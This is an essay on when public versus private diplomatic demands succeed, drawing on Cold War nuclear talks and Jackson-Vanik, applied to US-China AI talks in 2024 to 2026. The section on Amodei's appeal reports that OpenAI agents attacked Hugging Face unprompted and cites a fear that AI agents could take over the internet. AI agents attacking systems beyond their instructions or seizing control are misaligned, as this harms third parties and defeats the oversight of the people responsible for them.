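States went easier on countries with which they had strategic ties, measured by similar voting at the United Nations, military alliances, arms sales and aid. But a country was more likely to accept a critical recommendation from a state with those ties than a substantially identical one from a state without them. The comparison controlled for the subject and severity of each recommendation and for stable differences between countries.

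Terman and Voeten argue that criticising a partner puts a valuable relationship at risk, so the partner takes the criticism as a sign that the critic cares. Governments expect criticism from rivals and can dismiss it as an attempt to make them look bad. Accepting it may even look like submission. The British respondents reacted similarly when they turned against polite Chinese messages because they distrusted Beijing. This suggests that Beijing would find a request for AI incident reports easier to accept from a friendly government than from Washington, even if the wording were identical.

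Collective condemnation can also show that a state lacks allies. Terman and Voeten describe earlier research on the UN Human Rights Commission, the present council's predecessor. A vote against a state there revealed both its poor record and its failure to gather enough allies to block the vote. International lenders could treat that as a sign of the state's weak standing. China has many partners at the United Nations, so others would learn more about its standing from a lost vote on AI than from another American speech.

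However, governments don't always carry out the recommendations they accept. In a study that Terman and Voeten cite, within two and a half years governments had at least partly implemented 48 percent of the recommendations they accepted and 19 percent of those they didn't. The gap may arise because a public promise binds a government, or because governments accept what they already planned to do. In an interview about her later book, reported in UChicago News' *When does shaming work*, Terman said that in many cases shaming "incites a backlash" and makes human rights practices worse.

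### Words and actions in the Berlin crisis

In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly gave the United States, Britain and France six months to withdraw from West Berlin. The crisis that followed lasted on and off until 1963 and left an unusually full archive. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) uses that archive to test which Soviet signals made the White House think Moscow was willing to use force.

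The researchers gathered more than 18,000 documents, including State Department cables reporting what Soviet officials told Americans privately, a US monitoring service's transcripts of Soviet public statements, and internal White House papers showing how American leaders interpreted these statements. They labelled about 1,900 passages by hand according to whether the Soviets expressed, or the Americans perceived, a Soviet willingness to use force, then trained a statistical model on those labels to classify the rest. They also used newspaper reports to identify 91 hostile acts, such as stopping a military convoy or testing a nuclear weapon.

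They then compared each week's signals with the number of White House documents expressing concern about Soviet resolve. The table gives their estimates for one additional signal, counting only statements from high-ranking Soviet officials and allowing for other events.

| One additional signal | Immediate change in worried White House documents | Long-run change |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | +4.5% | +11.6% |
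| Private threat | +2.1% | +5.4% |
| Public threat | +1.1% | +2.8% |

Acts had about twice the effect of private threats. The effect of public threats was too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero, but it could also have been as large as that of private threats. The evidence that acts and private threats had an effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that privacy made threats more convincing.

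Katagiri and Min think public statements are less informative because they are so numerous and address several audiences at once. A rival may mistake a speech meant to reassure an ally or please voters for a threat, or may miss a real threat among routine denunciations. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the United States put its forces on high alert to impress Moscow. Many Soviet leaders instead concluded that President Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

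The same problem arises whenever members of a government make conflicting statements. Min made this point in 2018 about Donald Trump, who threatened North Korea in tweets while others in his administration made calmer statements. On AI, Beijing hears from the president, the Treasury, Congress and the heads of American companies, and must work out who speaks for Washington.

But the Berlin study measured what Americans believed, not what they conceded, and a target can take a threat seriously and still refuse the demand. The Western powers stayed in West Berlin throughout the crisis, and Khrushchev had withdrawn his ultimatum by May 1959. The study also covers only one crisis, in which the stakes were extremely high.

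### Why public demands can fail without publicity doing harm

A researcher could test the value of privacy more directly by comparing how often private and public demands succeed, but the comparison would be misleading if governments handled their easier disputes in private.

Suppose Washington makes 100 demands of various governments. The targets agree to 80 percent of the 60 easy demands and 20 percent of the 40 hard ones, and publicity doesn't affect whether they agree. Washington makes the easy demands privately and announces the hard ones, perhaps to show voters that it is trying.

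| How Washington makes the demands | Number | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately (all easy) | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Publicly (all hard) | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Total | 100 | 56 | 56% |

If Washington had announced the easy demands too, 48 of them would still have succeeded. But a researcher with access to every file would see a gap of 60 percentage points between the success rates of private and public demands, and might conclude that publicity ruins demands. A researcher who relied on newspapers would see only the public demands and think that demands work one time in five, when they actually work more than half the time.

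Publicity could look harmful even if it helped. If it raised the success rate of hard demands from 20 to 30 percent, that rate would still be far below the 80 percent for private demands. To find the effect of publicity, the researcher would have to compare demands of equal difficulty. If publicity made no difference and Washington had made 20 of the hard demands privately and 20 publicly, it would have expected four successes from each group.

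The bias can also make public demands look more effective than they are. A president who learns that a target is about to give in may quickly make the demand in public to claim the credit. Governments also drop some demands they think are hopeless, so those failures never enter the data. Without knowing why a government went public, we can't be sure whether to adjust the figures up or down.

Terman and Voeten come closest to a fair comparison, because they set similar recommendations from different countries side by side. Friendly states may still raise only the points they know a partner is ready to concede, which would make their criticism look more persuasive than it is. Every recommendation in the data is also public, so this design can't isolate the effect of publicity. The Berlin study follows one dispute from week to week, which avoids mixing easy disputes with hard ones, though Soviet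 officials still chose when to threaten and through which channel.

Sechser's data contain dozens of cases in which public pressure worked, so we can conclude that it sometimes works without solving this problem. The size of the advantage for groups, or for threats backed by a show of force, is much less certain. None of these datasets can be used to estimate how much publicity by itself raises or lowers the chance that a target will agree.

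### How far the record applies to AI

Sechser's rules would exclude the demands that Washington and Beijing have made of each other over AI, because neither has threatened force. His cases are also weak evidence about China today. China was the most frequent target in his data, appearing 24 times, but mainly because Japan threatened it repeatedly in the 1930s, when China was much the weaker country.

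Sanctions are a closer match because they include export controls and tariffs that the two countries already use. But almost half of the 1,412 cases were purely about trade, and a trade concession is easier to reverse than a slowdown in AI development. Sanctions disputes with a known end also lasted 2.4 years on average, long enough for several generations of AI models to appear.

These datasets also describe one state pressing another, whereas an AI agreement would probably bind both. The most relevant successes may therefore be the 192 negotiated settlements that make up the difference between 384 and 576 in the sanctions data. In those cases, the state that applied the pressure usually had to concede something as well. In nearly all cases, the coders found no evidence on whether it offered inducements, so a researcher can't tell from the data whether a demand for AI safety tests would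 be more likely to succeed if paired with an offer on chips.

The human rights reviews resemble AI talks more closely in one respect, because they concern how a government regulates activity within its own borders. But agreeing is less dangerous for the government, because a country that reforms its prisons doesn't fall behind a military rival. Outsiders can also often learn whether a government has changed a law or released a prisoner. But a promise to keep AI training below an agreed limit has to be kept every day, inside buildings that foreigners can't enter, so a researcher adding it to one of these datasets might not know whether to record a success or a failure.

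## Nuclear negotiations: four demands and their results

The cables, letters and Politburo papers from some nuclear negotiations are now public. They show what else was worrying leaders when a demand arrived, which helps in judging whether the demand changed their positions.

### The quarrel over inspections, 1958 to 1963

In October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on ending all nuclear tests. Each could detect a test in the atmosphere from far away, but on a seismometer a small underground test looked much like an earthquake. Washington therefore demanded the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. Moscow first wanted a veto over inspections, then offered to accept three a year. In November 1961 it withdrew that offer, arguing that instruments were enough and that the West only wanted to send in spies, according to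 TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*.

The suspicion had some basis. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) notes that President Eisenhower's government also valued inspection as a way to open up Soviet society. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also had something to hide, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness.

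The dispute was over the number of inspections. The United States wanted to inspect one in five of the tremors that instruments couldn't identify. Dean (1963), in *171. Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, gives the arithmetic he used as chief American negotiator. Soviet scientists said there were at most 60 such tremors a year, which would mean 12 inspections, while American scientists thought there could be 100, which would mean 20.

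Suppose there are 60 unidentified tremors in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three inspections give them a 5 percent chance of picking the test, and twelve give them a 20 percent chance. If five of the tremors are secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one is 23 percent with three inspections and 69 percent with twelve. Real inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors, but the difference between three and twelve inspections was still worth arguing about.

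| Date | Inspections a year Washington asked for | Inspections a year Moscow offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Spring 1963 | 7 (Kennedy would privately consider 5 or 6) | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Dropped the request | None |

The governments came closest after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Dean had talked privately in New York with Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Dean said he had rejected two or three inspections and named eight to ten. The Soviets said they had understood him to mean two to four. Dean's aide confirmed Dean's figures, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to the State Department's published records. But Kuznetsov recalled Dean speaking earlier of a "small" number, which each side could interpret as it liked.

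According to Wittner's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, Khrushchev persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three inspections. He made the offer to President Kennedy in a letter of 19 December. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy replied that Dean had said eight to ten. Kennedy added that he had hoped Moscow would match this large cut in the American figure. The White House published the reply on 20 January.

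A Soviet official named Zhukov told Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, that the Soviet leadership felt "hoodwinked". Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, recorded this in the Office of the Historian's *295. Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. Zhukov also said that Khrushchev needed results to show for his policy of seeking agreements with the West. Khrushchev had to fear the reaction of the small group of colleagues who could remove him, and who did so in October 1964. He had just won their consent to a concession and would have had to tell them that the Americans wanted more.

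By spring the two governments may have been only two inspections apart, but neither closed the gap. A more tactful American demand might not have closed it. In July 1962 Llewellyn Thompson, the departing American ambassador in Moscow, had predicted that Khrushchev would accept one or two inspections at most and probably none. Thompson thought Khrushchev wanted to conceal his weakness, according to the Office of the Historian's *200. Editorial Note*.

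### An offer of restraint, and a treaty without inspectors

Kennedy tried a different approach in a speech at American University on 10 June 1963. He called on Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union, promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and announced new talks in Moscow. According to the Office of the Historian's *328. Editorial Note*, Khrushchev later told Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt.

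The talks opened on 15 July, and Khrushchev at once withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. Harriman and his British colleague saw no point in arguing. They turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could check from outside the others' territory. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July. To reach agreement, Washington gave up a clause allowing peaceful explosions, while Moscow accepted a clause allowing a country to withdraw and stopped insisting on a non-aggression pact.

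Better terms can't explain why Khrushchev changed his mind about a limited ban, because Washington had proposed this kind of ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and he rejected it out of hand until the late spring of 1963. The speech can't explain why he agreed to the Moscow talks, because Kennedy announced them in it and Khrushchev had therefore agreed before he heard it.

Harriman gave another explanation in a cable of 18 July, summarised in the Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note*. He argued that Khrushchev's chief concern was his quarrel with China over the leadership of world communism. A treaty that most countries signed and China refused would isolate Beijing. The timing fits, because Soviet and Chinese leaders were holding bitter talks in Moscow in the same weeks. The missile crisis fits less well as the sole cause, since Khrushchev kept refusing a limited ban for months after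 it. The speech probably made the treaty easier for him to defend to his colleagues, but he already had a reason to want it.

The disputed number of inspections was soon out of date because detection improved. In a secret history of its own work, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) reported that by July 1965 three inspections a year would catch as much as seven would have in 1963. In the example with 60 tremors, this would be true if better instruments left only about 26 unidentified. American officials discussed whether to accept two or three inspections if Moscow offered them again, but Moscow did not. When Washington said publicly in April 1965 that it was ready to re-examine its requirements, the Soviet delegate answered that the obstacles were political, not scientific.

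The same history casts doubt on whether the whole American government wanted its demand met. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, argued in 1965 that a few inspections would hardly help, because nobody would ask to inspect the site of a test that no instrument had detected. They thought a complete ban would do more military harm than good, so a Soviet refusal suited officials who shared that view.

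### The inspections Washington decided it didn't want

In March 1987, during negotiations with the Soviet Union over land-based missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,500 miles, the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place". Moscow's agreement surprised American officials. Washington had publicly demanded tough inspections for years, and Moscow had always refused before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. TIME reported that year that some American hard-liners were counting on another refusal. An American diplomat recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that opponents of any treaty argued for inspection terms that were "deliberately unrealistic".

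Gorbachev accepted the idea and went further. In April he offered Secretary of State George Shultz more thorough inspection than Washington was prepared for, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of documents from both governments. In August his foreign minister proposed very strict inspection of chemical weapons installations as well as missile sites and factories.

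The FBI, the CIA and some of America's allies now resisted, because they feared that Moscow would really agree. A Pentagon official told TIME that the thought of Soviet inspectors in an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall". In ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), Maynard Glitman, who led the American delegation, says his team kept imagining ways the Soviets might cheat and writing rules to stop them, and every rule applied to the United States too. In the end the draft would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory, which a White House official called the "Fruit Loops problem".

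In late August Washington dropped its request to station inspectors permanently at missile factories and asked for far fewer surprise visits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. The State Department explained that Gorbachev had meanwhile agreed to eliminate all these missiles worldwide, whereas the earlier plan would have left each side 100 warheads. A total ban is easier to check because a single missile found anywhere proves a violation.

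That explanation is sound but incomplete. On the day of the announcement, Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger warned that the Soviets might use inspections to acquire American technology. The department had said factory inspectors would be unnecessary because the factories would close. But the plant at Votkinsk went on making a different missile that looked much like a banned one, so the final treaty let Americans monitor the plant continuously.

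Glitman doubted that the Soviets meant everything they offered, and thought they were trying to look more open than the Americans. The Americans never tested the most generous offers, so nobody can be sure they were sincere. But the Soviets did accept a treaty that allowed inspections for up to 13 years, and Glitman says the system worked quite well.

A government that demands inspections should therefore first consider what would happen if the other side agreed. If Washington asked to send inspectors into Chinese AI labs, Beijing could ask to send its own to Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies and the agencies that protect their secrets might object as strongly as the people who protected missile makers' secrets did. If Washington then withdrew its demand, Beijing would have reason to think the demand had been a pretext. Officials who don't want an agreement can also make an extreme demand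 to provoke a refusal, then blame the other side.

### Why Gorbachev said yes

American pressure doesn't explain much of Gorbachev's acceptance, because the same demand had failed with his predecessors. Soviet papers point to other motives. On 25 February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to stop tying a deal on these missiles to limits on long-range weapons and missile defence. Yakovlev's reasons were mostly about politics abroad. He argued that only a bold Soviet initiative could get serious talks moving, because President Reagan was weak after the Iran-Contra scandal and had less than two years left in office. He thought it would also repair the political damage in Europe from the nuclear tests Moscow was about to resume. The Politburo agreed the next day.

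Moscow also had something to gain. The Soviet military supported the treaty because it would remove the American missiles in Europe, which could reach Soviet targets within minutes. The Soviet Union gave up more missiles in exchange, destroying 1,846 while the United States destroyed 846. The Soviet total included 239 new, highly mobile missiles that Moscow said had too short a range to fall under the treaty, and many Soviet officers resented losing them.

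One concession came from a private request. Moscow also wanted West Germany to give up 72 old missiles that carried American warheads, but Washington refused to bargain over an ally's weapons. Reagan privately appealed to Chancellor Helmut Kohl. On 26 August Kohl announced, as his own decision, that he would scrap the missiles once the superpowers had carried out their treaty. Few West Germans could accuse him of obeying Moscow. But West Germans strongly favoured a deal, so he might have given way to a public demand too.

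### Trade in exchange for emigration

Another American demand was about how the Soviet Union treated its own citizens. Like a demand for safety rules at Chinese AI companies would, it concerned another country's internal affairs. In October 1972 the two governments signed an agreement that would have given Soviet goods normal American tariffs. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik wanted Congress to withhold those tariffs, and government credits, from communist countries that restricted emigration. They were mainly concerned with Soviet Jews. They campaigned publicly for more than two years, and their amendment became law in January 1975.

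| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–1970 | 8,975 in ten years | Jewish organisations rely on quiet diplomacy |
| 1971 | 12,877 | A worldwide public campaign begins |
| 1972 | 31,903 | The trade agreement; Jackson's campaign |
| 1973 | 34,933 | The House of Representatives passes the amendment in December |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Congress completes the law in December |
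| 1975 | 13,209 | The law takes effect; Moscow repudiates the trade agreement |

The figures up to 1973 come from the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Laws to Reduce Soviet Bars to Emigration Under Attack*. The last two are American government figures from the Reagan Library's *Soviet Emigration Highlights*, which gives a slightly lower total for 1973 (34,780).

Supporters of the law point to the first half of the table, arguing that ten years of quiet diplomacy achieved little and that emigration soared once the campaign went public. Critics point to the fall in emigration in the second half. But on the government's figures, emigration fell by 14,580 in 1974 and by another 6,991 in 1975, so two-thirds of the fall came before the law took effect. Moscow may have been reacting to the law's progress through Congress, though it already faced the threat of the law in 1973, when emigration peaked.

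In October 1974 Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, wrote to Jackson that Moscow had given assurances about emigration. In the letter, quoted by the Jewish Virtual Library, he wrote that the number of emigrants would "begin to rise promptly from the 1973 level". Jackson released the correspondence at the White House and named 60,000 a year as his benchmark. Within days the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, protested privately to Kissinger that Moscow had promised no such thing, and in December the Soviet press published his protest. Moscow had apparently been willing to let more people leave, but not to be seen promising an American senator a number.

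Congress was also reducing what Moscow stood to gain. According to *Soviet Jewish Emigration*, Senator Adlai Stevenson III, angry at Soviet conduct in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, won a limit of $300 million over four years on new American credits. Soviet leaders had been hoping for up to $40 billion, according to *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*. The limit was less than 1 percent of that. Gromyko protested before Congress passed the credit limit, so the limit can't be the only reason for Soviet anger. But Moscow repudiated the trade agreement in January, after both measures had passed. It probably resented the public demand all along, and had little reason to tolerate it with so little credit on offer.

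US-Soviet relations also mattered. The 1973 war had soured them and may have made Israel less attractive to people thinking of moving there. JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* traces how emigration rose and fell with these relations over almost two decades.

Later events support this view, since emigration changed while the law stayed the same. Emigration rose in 1978 and 1979, when Moscow again wanted trade and other benefits, and reached 213,042 in 1990 under Gorbachev. The law may still have helped in those years by making clear what Moscow would have to do to get normal tariffs. The law had less force when Moscow could do without normal tariffs. JTA's *Jackson-Vanik Measure Failed to Put Dent in U.S.-Soviet Trade* reports that trade between the two countries grew greatly in the years after the law passed, while only about 1,000 Jews a month were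 leaving. Nativ Education notes that scholars still disagree about whether the law helped or hindered emigration overall.

### China's refusal to join nuclear talks

In 2019 the Trump administration began demanding that China join the United States and Russia in talks to limit nuclear weapons. The New START treaty, which capped American and Russian long-range warheads, was due to expire in February 2021. China had roughly 300 warheads and the United States about 3,800.

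Washington very publicly demanded that China join its nuclear arms talks with Russia. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, China had already declined to attend, but the American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, posted a photograph of empty seats with Chinese flags in front of them. The next month Fu Cong, head of arms control at China's Foreign Ministry, said China would gladly take part if the United States cut its nuclear arsenal to the size of China's, which he clearly didn't expect it to do.

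The gap between the arsenals is enough to explain China's refusal, without assuming wounded pride. An agreement that froze the existing arsenals would have left China outnumbered by about twelve to one. Equal limits at the American level would not have constrained China's existing arsenal, and equal limits at China's level would have required the United States to scrap more than nine-tenths of its warheads. China would probably have refused a courteous private request as well, but the photograph made it harder for China to join later without seeming to have obeyed a demand.

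Quieter diplomacy under President Biden achieved a little more. Chinese officials came to Washington for arms control talks in November 2023, but Beijing suspended the talks the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States and Russia had extended New START for five years, and China had still not joined when it expired in February 2026. That left no treaty limiting American and Russian long-range arsenals, and so none for China to join. China's own stockpile had meanwhile roughly doubled, so waiting had strengthened its position.

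Chinese strategists also have a historical reason for distrust. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, reports that leading military thinkers in China describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They argue that Soviet concessions in arms talks with Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration and on AI policy towards China under Biden, expects Beijing to treat any limit on its AI in the same way.

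The 1987 missile treaty gives the Chinese argument some support. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and it collapsed four years later. But its economic and political failures had little to do with those missiles, and the treaty removed American missiles that the Soviet military feared. The argument is weak as history, but it can still affect what Beijing will accept, because a Chinese official who believes it will see even a fair exchange as the start of a decline.

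McGuire also attributes China's attitude to the fact that it never lived through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. The test ban may be another source, since China first encountered superpower arms control as its target. Kennedy's advisers wanted the treaty partly to hold back or isolate China, which was close to building its own bomb. Burr and Montford describe how the advisers even considered joint military action with Moscow against the Chinese programme, though Khrushchev ignored their hints.

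McGuire concludes from China's reluctance that Washington should widen its lead in AI as far as possible, until Beijing wants talks to restrain the United States. The missile treaty is a partial precedent, because Moscow wanted American missiles out of Europe and Washington was willing to destroy them. McGuire's plan would likewise work only if Washington eventually accepted limits on its own AI and Beijing believed that it would. If Beijing believes the Soviet Union declined by conceding to a stronger rival, it may respond to pressure by trying harder to catch up.

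### What separated the agreements from the refusals

| | Test ban, 1958–1963 | Missiles, 1987 | Emigration, 1972–1975 | China's arsenal, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How public was the demand? | Public conference, with private talks and letters | Public for years; details in closed talks | Very public | Very public |
| Would the demanding state be bound too? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but from a far larger arsenal |
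| How strong was the target? | Weaker, and anxious to hide it | Roughly equal in nuclear weapons | Roughly equal in nuclear weapons | Far weaker in nuclear weapons |
| What could the target gain? | A way to isolate China; calmer relations | Removal of missiles aimed at it | Tariffs and credits, until Congress cut the credits | Very little |
| Result | Refused inspections; signed a narrower treaty | Accepted | Let more people leave, then fewer | Refused |

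Washington made all four demands in public, so publicity alone can't explain why some succeeded and others failed. In three cases the most useful work happened in private, through Cousins's visits to Khrushchev, Reagan's appeal to Kohl and Kissinger's exchanges with Moscow. Kissinger's understanding collapsed soon after Jackson announced it. This case is the best evidence of the four that publicity itself did harm, although the credit limit makes even that uncertain.

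What the target could gain fits the results better. Moscow signed when a treaty gave it something it wanted and bound Washington to the same rules. It stopped cooperating on emigration as the reward shrank, and China refused a demand that offered it almost nothing. But these are only four famous cases. Both treaties also combined mutual limits with a gain for the target, so we can't tell which mattered more.

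An older case supports the same conclusion. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. The rules would have applied to everyone, but only the United States had the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites research concluding that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. A worldwide freeze on AI training at today's level would also formally treat every country alike, and Beijing could object to it on the same grounds.

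A state's relative strength can affect why it resists inspection. Khrushchev resisted inspectors partly because they would have seen how small his arsenal was. In 1987, American officials feared that inspectors would steal advanced technology. In negotiations over AI, Chinese labs might not want Washington to know exactly how far behind they are or which chips they are using, while American labs would worry about theft. A proposal for mutual inspection could therefore fail even if neither government was hiding a violation.

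The 1963 solution would be difficult to copy for AI because AI work is so hard to observe from outside. Harriman could drop the demand for inspectors because the remaining ban covered only tests that outsiders could detect. As a result, both countries moved their testing underground and kept developing weapons. If Washington and Beijing limited only the AI work that each can observe from outside, their companies might likewise shift their effort to work that the other government cannot observe.

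## The US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

Nothing the United States and China have agreed so far limits what AI either country may train or release, so they have not had to work out how to observe each other's AI work. They have made smaller agreements, often within weeks of complaining about each other in public. The table lists the public complaints and the agreed terms separately.

| Date | Demand, complaint or appeal | Public response | Agreed terms |
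|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Washington objects to misuse of AI, Beijing to US restrictions | Neither concedes anything | None |
| November 2024 | Washington presses for nuclear arms talks | Beijing has suspended them | Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Washington wants to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Beijing confirms talks but gives no agenda | An official AI dialogue |
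| 30 August 2026 | A Chinese state-linked account sets a condition for talks | Washington announces no step to meet it | None |
| 12–15 September 2026 | Amodei calls for a slowdown and continued chip limits | Trump rejects a slowdown; Beijing condemns "threat narratives" | None |
| 23–26 September 2026 | Trump says China wants to halt American progress | Xi calls for human control of AI | An incident channel and more dialogue |
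| November 2026 | Washington tightens its chip limits | Beijing has vowed to retaliate against such curbs | By the American account, humans take part in major military decisions |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, behind closed doors. The next day each government published its own summary. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans had raised misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and the Chinese had protested against "restrictions and pressure" on their AI industry. Washington didn't say which misuse it meant, so Beijing could hardly have complied. The two sides issued no joint statement, but both called the talks constructive.

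On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. In CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*, Robert Daly of the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, called the statement the first nuclear agreement of its kind between the two countries.

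It is doubtful that the Geneva talks led to this statement. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from AI Safety in China, credits them with it, but Asia Financial reports that they probably didn't touch on nuclear decisions. The statement was also easy to make. It bound both countries equally and required no visible change, neither country had said it wanted AI to launch nuclear weapons, and nobody proposed to verify compliance. Beijing accepted it after resisting months of pressure from Washington to discuss the size of China's nuclear arsenal, which could have led to real limits.

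### The Beijing summit of May 2026

For two years after Geneva, the governments held no formal talks on AI risks and argued mostly about chips. President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, though Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had spoken on television of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. According to Geopolitechs, Trump also wanted some guardrails but told Fox News that it was hard to agree on them while the countries were competing.

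AI technology had changed since the Geneva talks. That spring Anthropic had withheld a model called Mythos from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy institute in Beijing, cited Mythos as evidence that AI capabilities were growing fast. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

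AI Safety in China also records what Chinese experts considered acceptable that month. Xiao, who also proposed a pause in sanctions, favoured technical exchanges on testing and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supported exchanging incident reports and evaluation methods, provided both countries did so. She added that China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance rules that the United States alone had defined. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested building on the nuclear statement, and told the news agency AFP that discussing chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. None of them spoke for the government, but their proposals are a useful baseline because they predate the quarrel in September.

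Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, which would have meant mid-July at the latest. They began in September.

### A condition from Beijing

On 30 August, as officials were preparing to meet, a social media account called Yuyuantantian posted two demands. The account has ties to the state broadcaster CCTV and often signals official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The post said the United States must prove, before any "substantive" talks, that its AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. It also said the participants must jointly decide which AI issues were real security threats and which were only technological competition.

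The talks went ahead within four weeks, and neither government reported that Washington had supplied any such proof. Either the condition was not firm or Beijing didn't regard the talks as substantive. The demand was therefore a poor predictor of the terms on which Beijing would agree to talk. Beijing had made it through a semi-official account, so no minister had to withdraw it.

### A company leader's appeal

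In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without being asked. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would let independent evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they could, while taking seriously how hard verification is.

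Beijing objected to how Amodei connected the last two steps. He argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as they led China, and concluded that they should keep this lead "as large as possible" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). He therefore asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

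By Amodei's reasoning, if American companies are eight months ahead of China, they can give up to eight months to safety work without falling behind. They could give only three if China narrowed the gap to three months, and twelve if chip controls widened it to twelve. This makes sense from Washington's position, but to Beijing it is a safety plan that works better the further China falls behind.

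People in Washington told Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, that the United States would be more comfortable slowing down once it was further ahead, but nobody could say how far ahead was enough. If no lead is ever enough, China would bear the restrictions now, and the United States might never slow down later as expected.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the appeal. Altman said OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump did not back the appeal. On 13 September he said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports. He made his "SICK conspiracy" remark the next day.

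### How Chinese commentators read it

The state-run newspaper Global Times responded on 13 September with a commentary calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". It accused Amodei of wanting to choke China's development first and then offer conditional talks about slowing down, according to Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*. The summary is hostile but not absurd, because Amodei had linked the length of a slowdown to the size of the American lead.

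Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen whom Stan quotes, explained why one executive's essay could be treated as American strategy even though the American president had rejected it. Liu argued that once people describe AI as a technology that decides national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. Existing policy also supported this reading. Washington was already restricting chip sales, and its security agencies had just accused Chinese companies of copying American models. The government thus supported the part of the essay that would hold China back but not the part that would restrain American companies, so a Chinese official could ignore the difference between Anthropic and the White House and still predict American policy fairly well.

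Trump's objection was almost the opposite of the Chinese one. He said only China welcomed what was happening, according to Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026), a Chinese news report. Trump and Chinese state media were thus each telling their own public that a slowdown would serve the other country.

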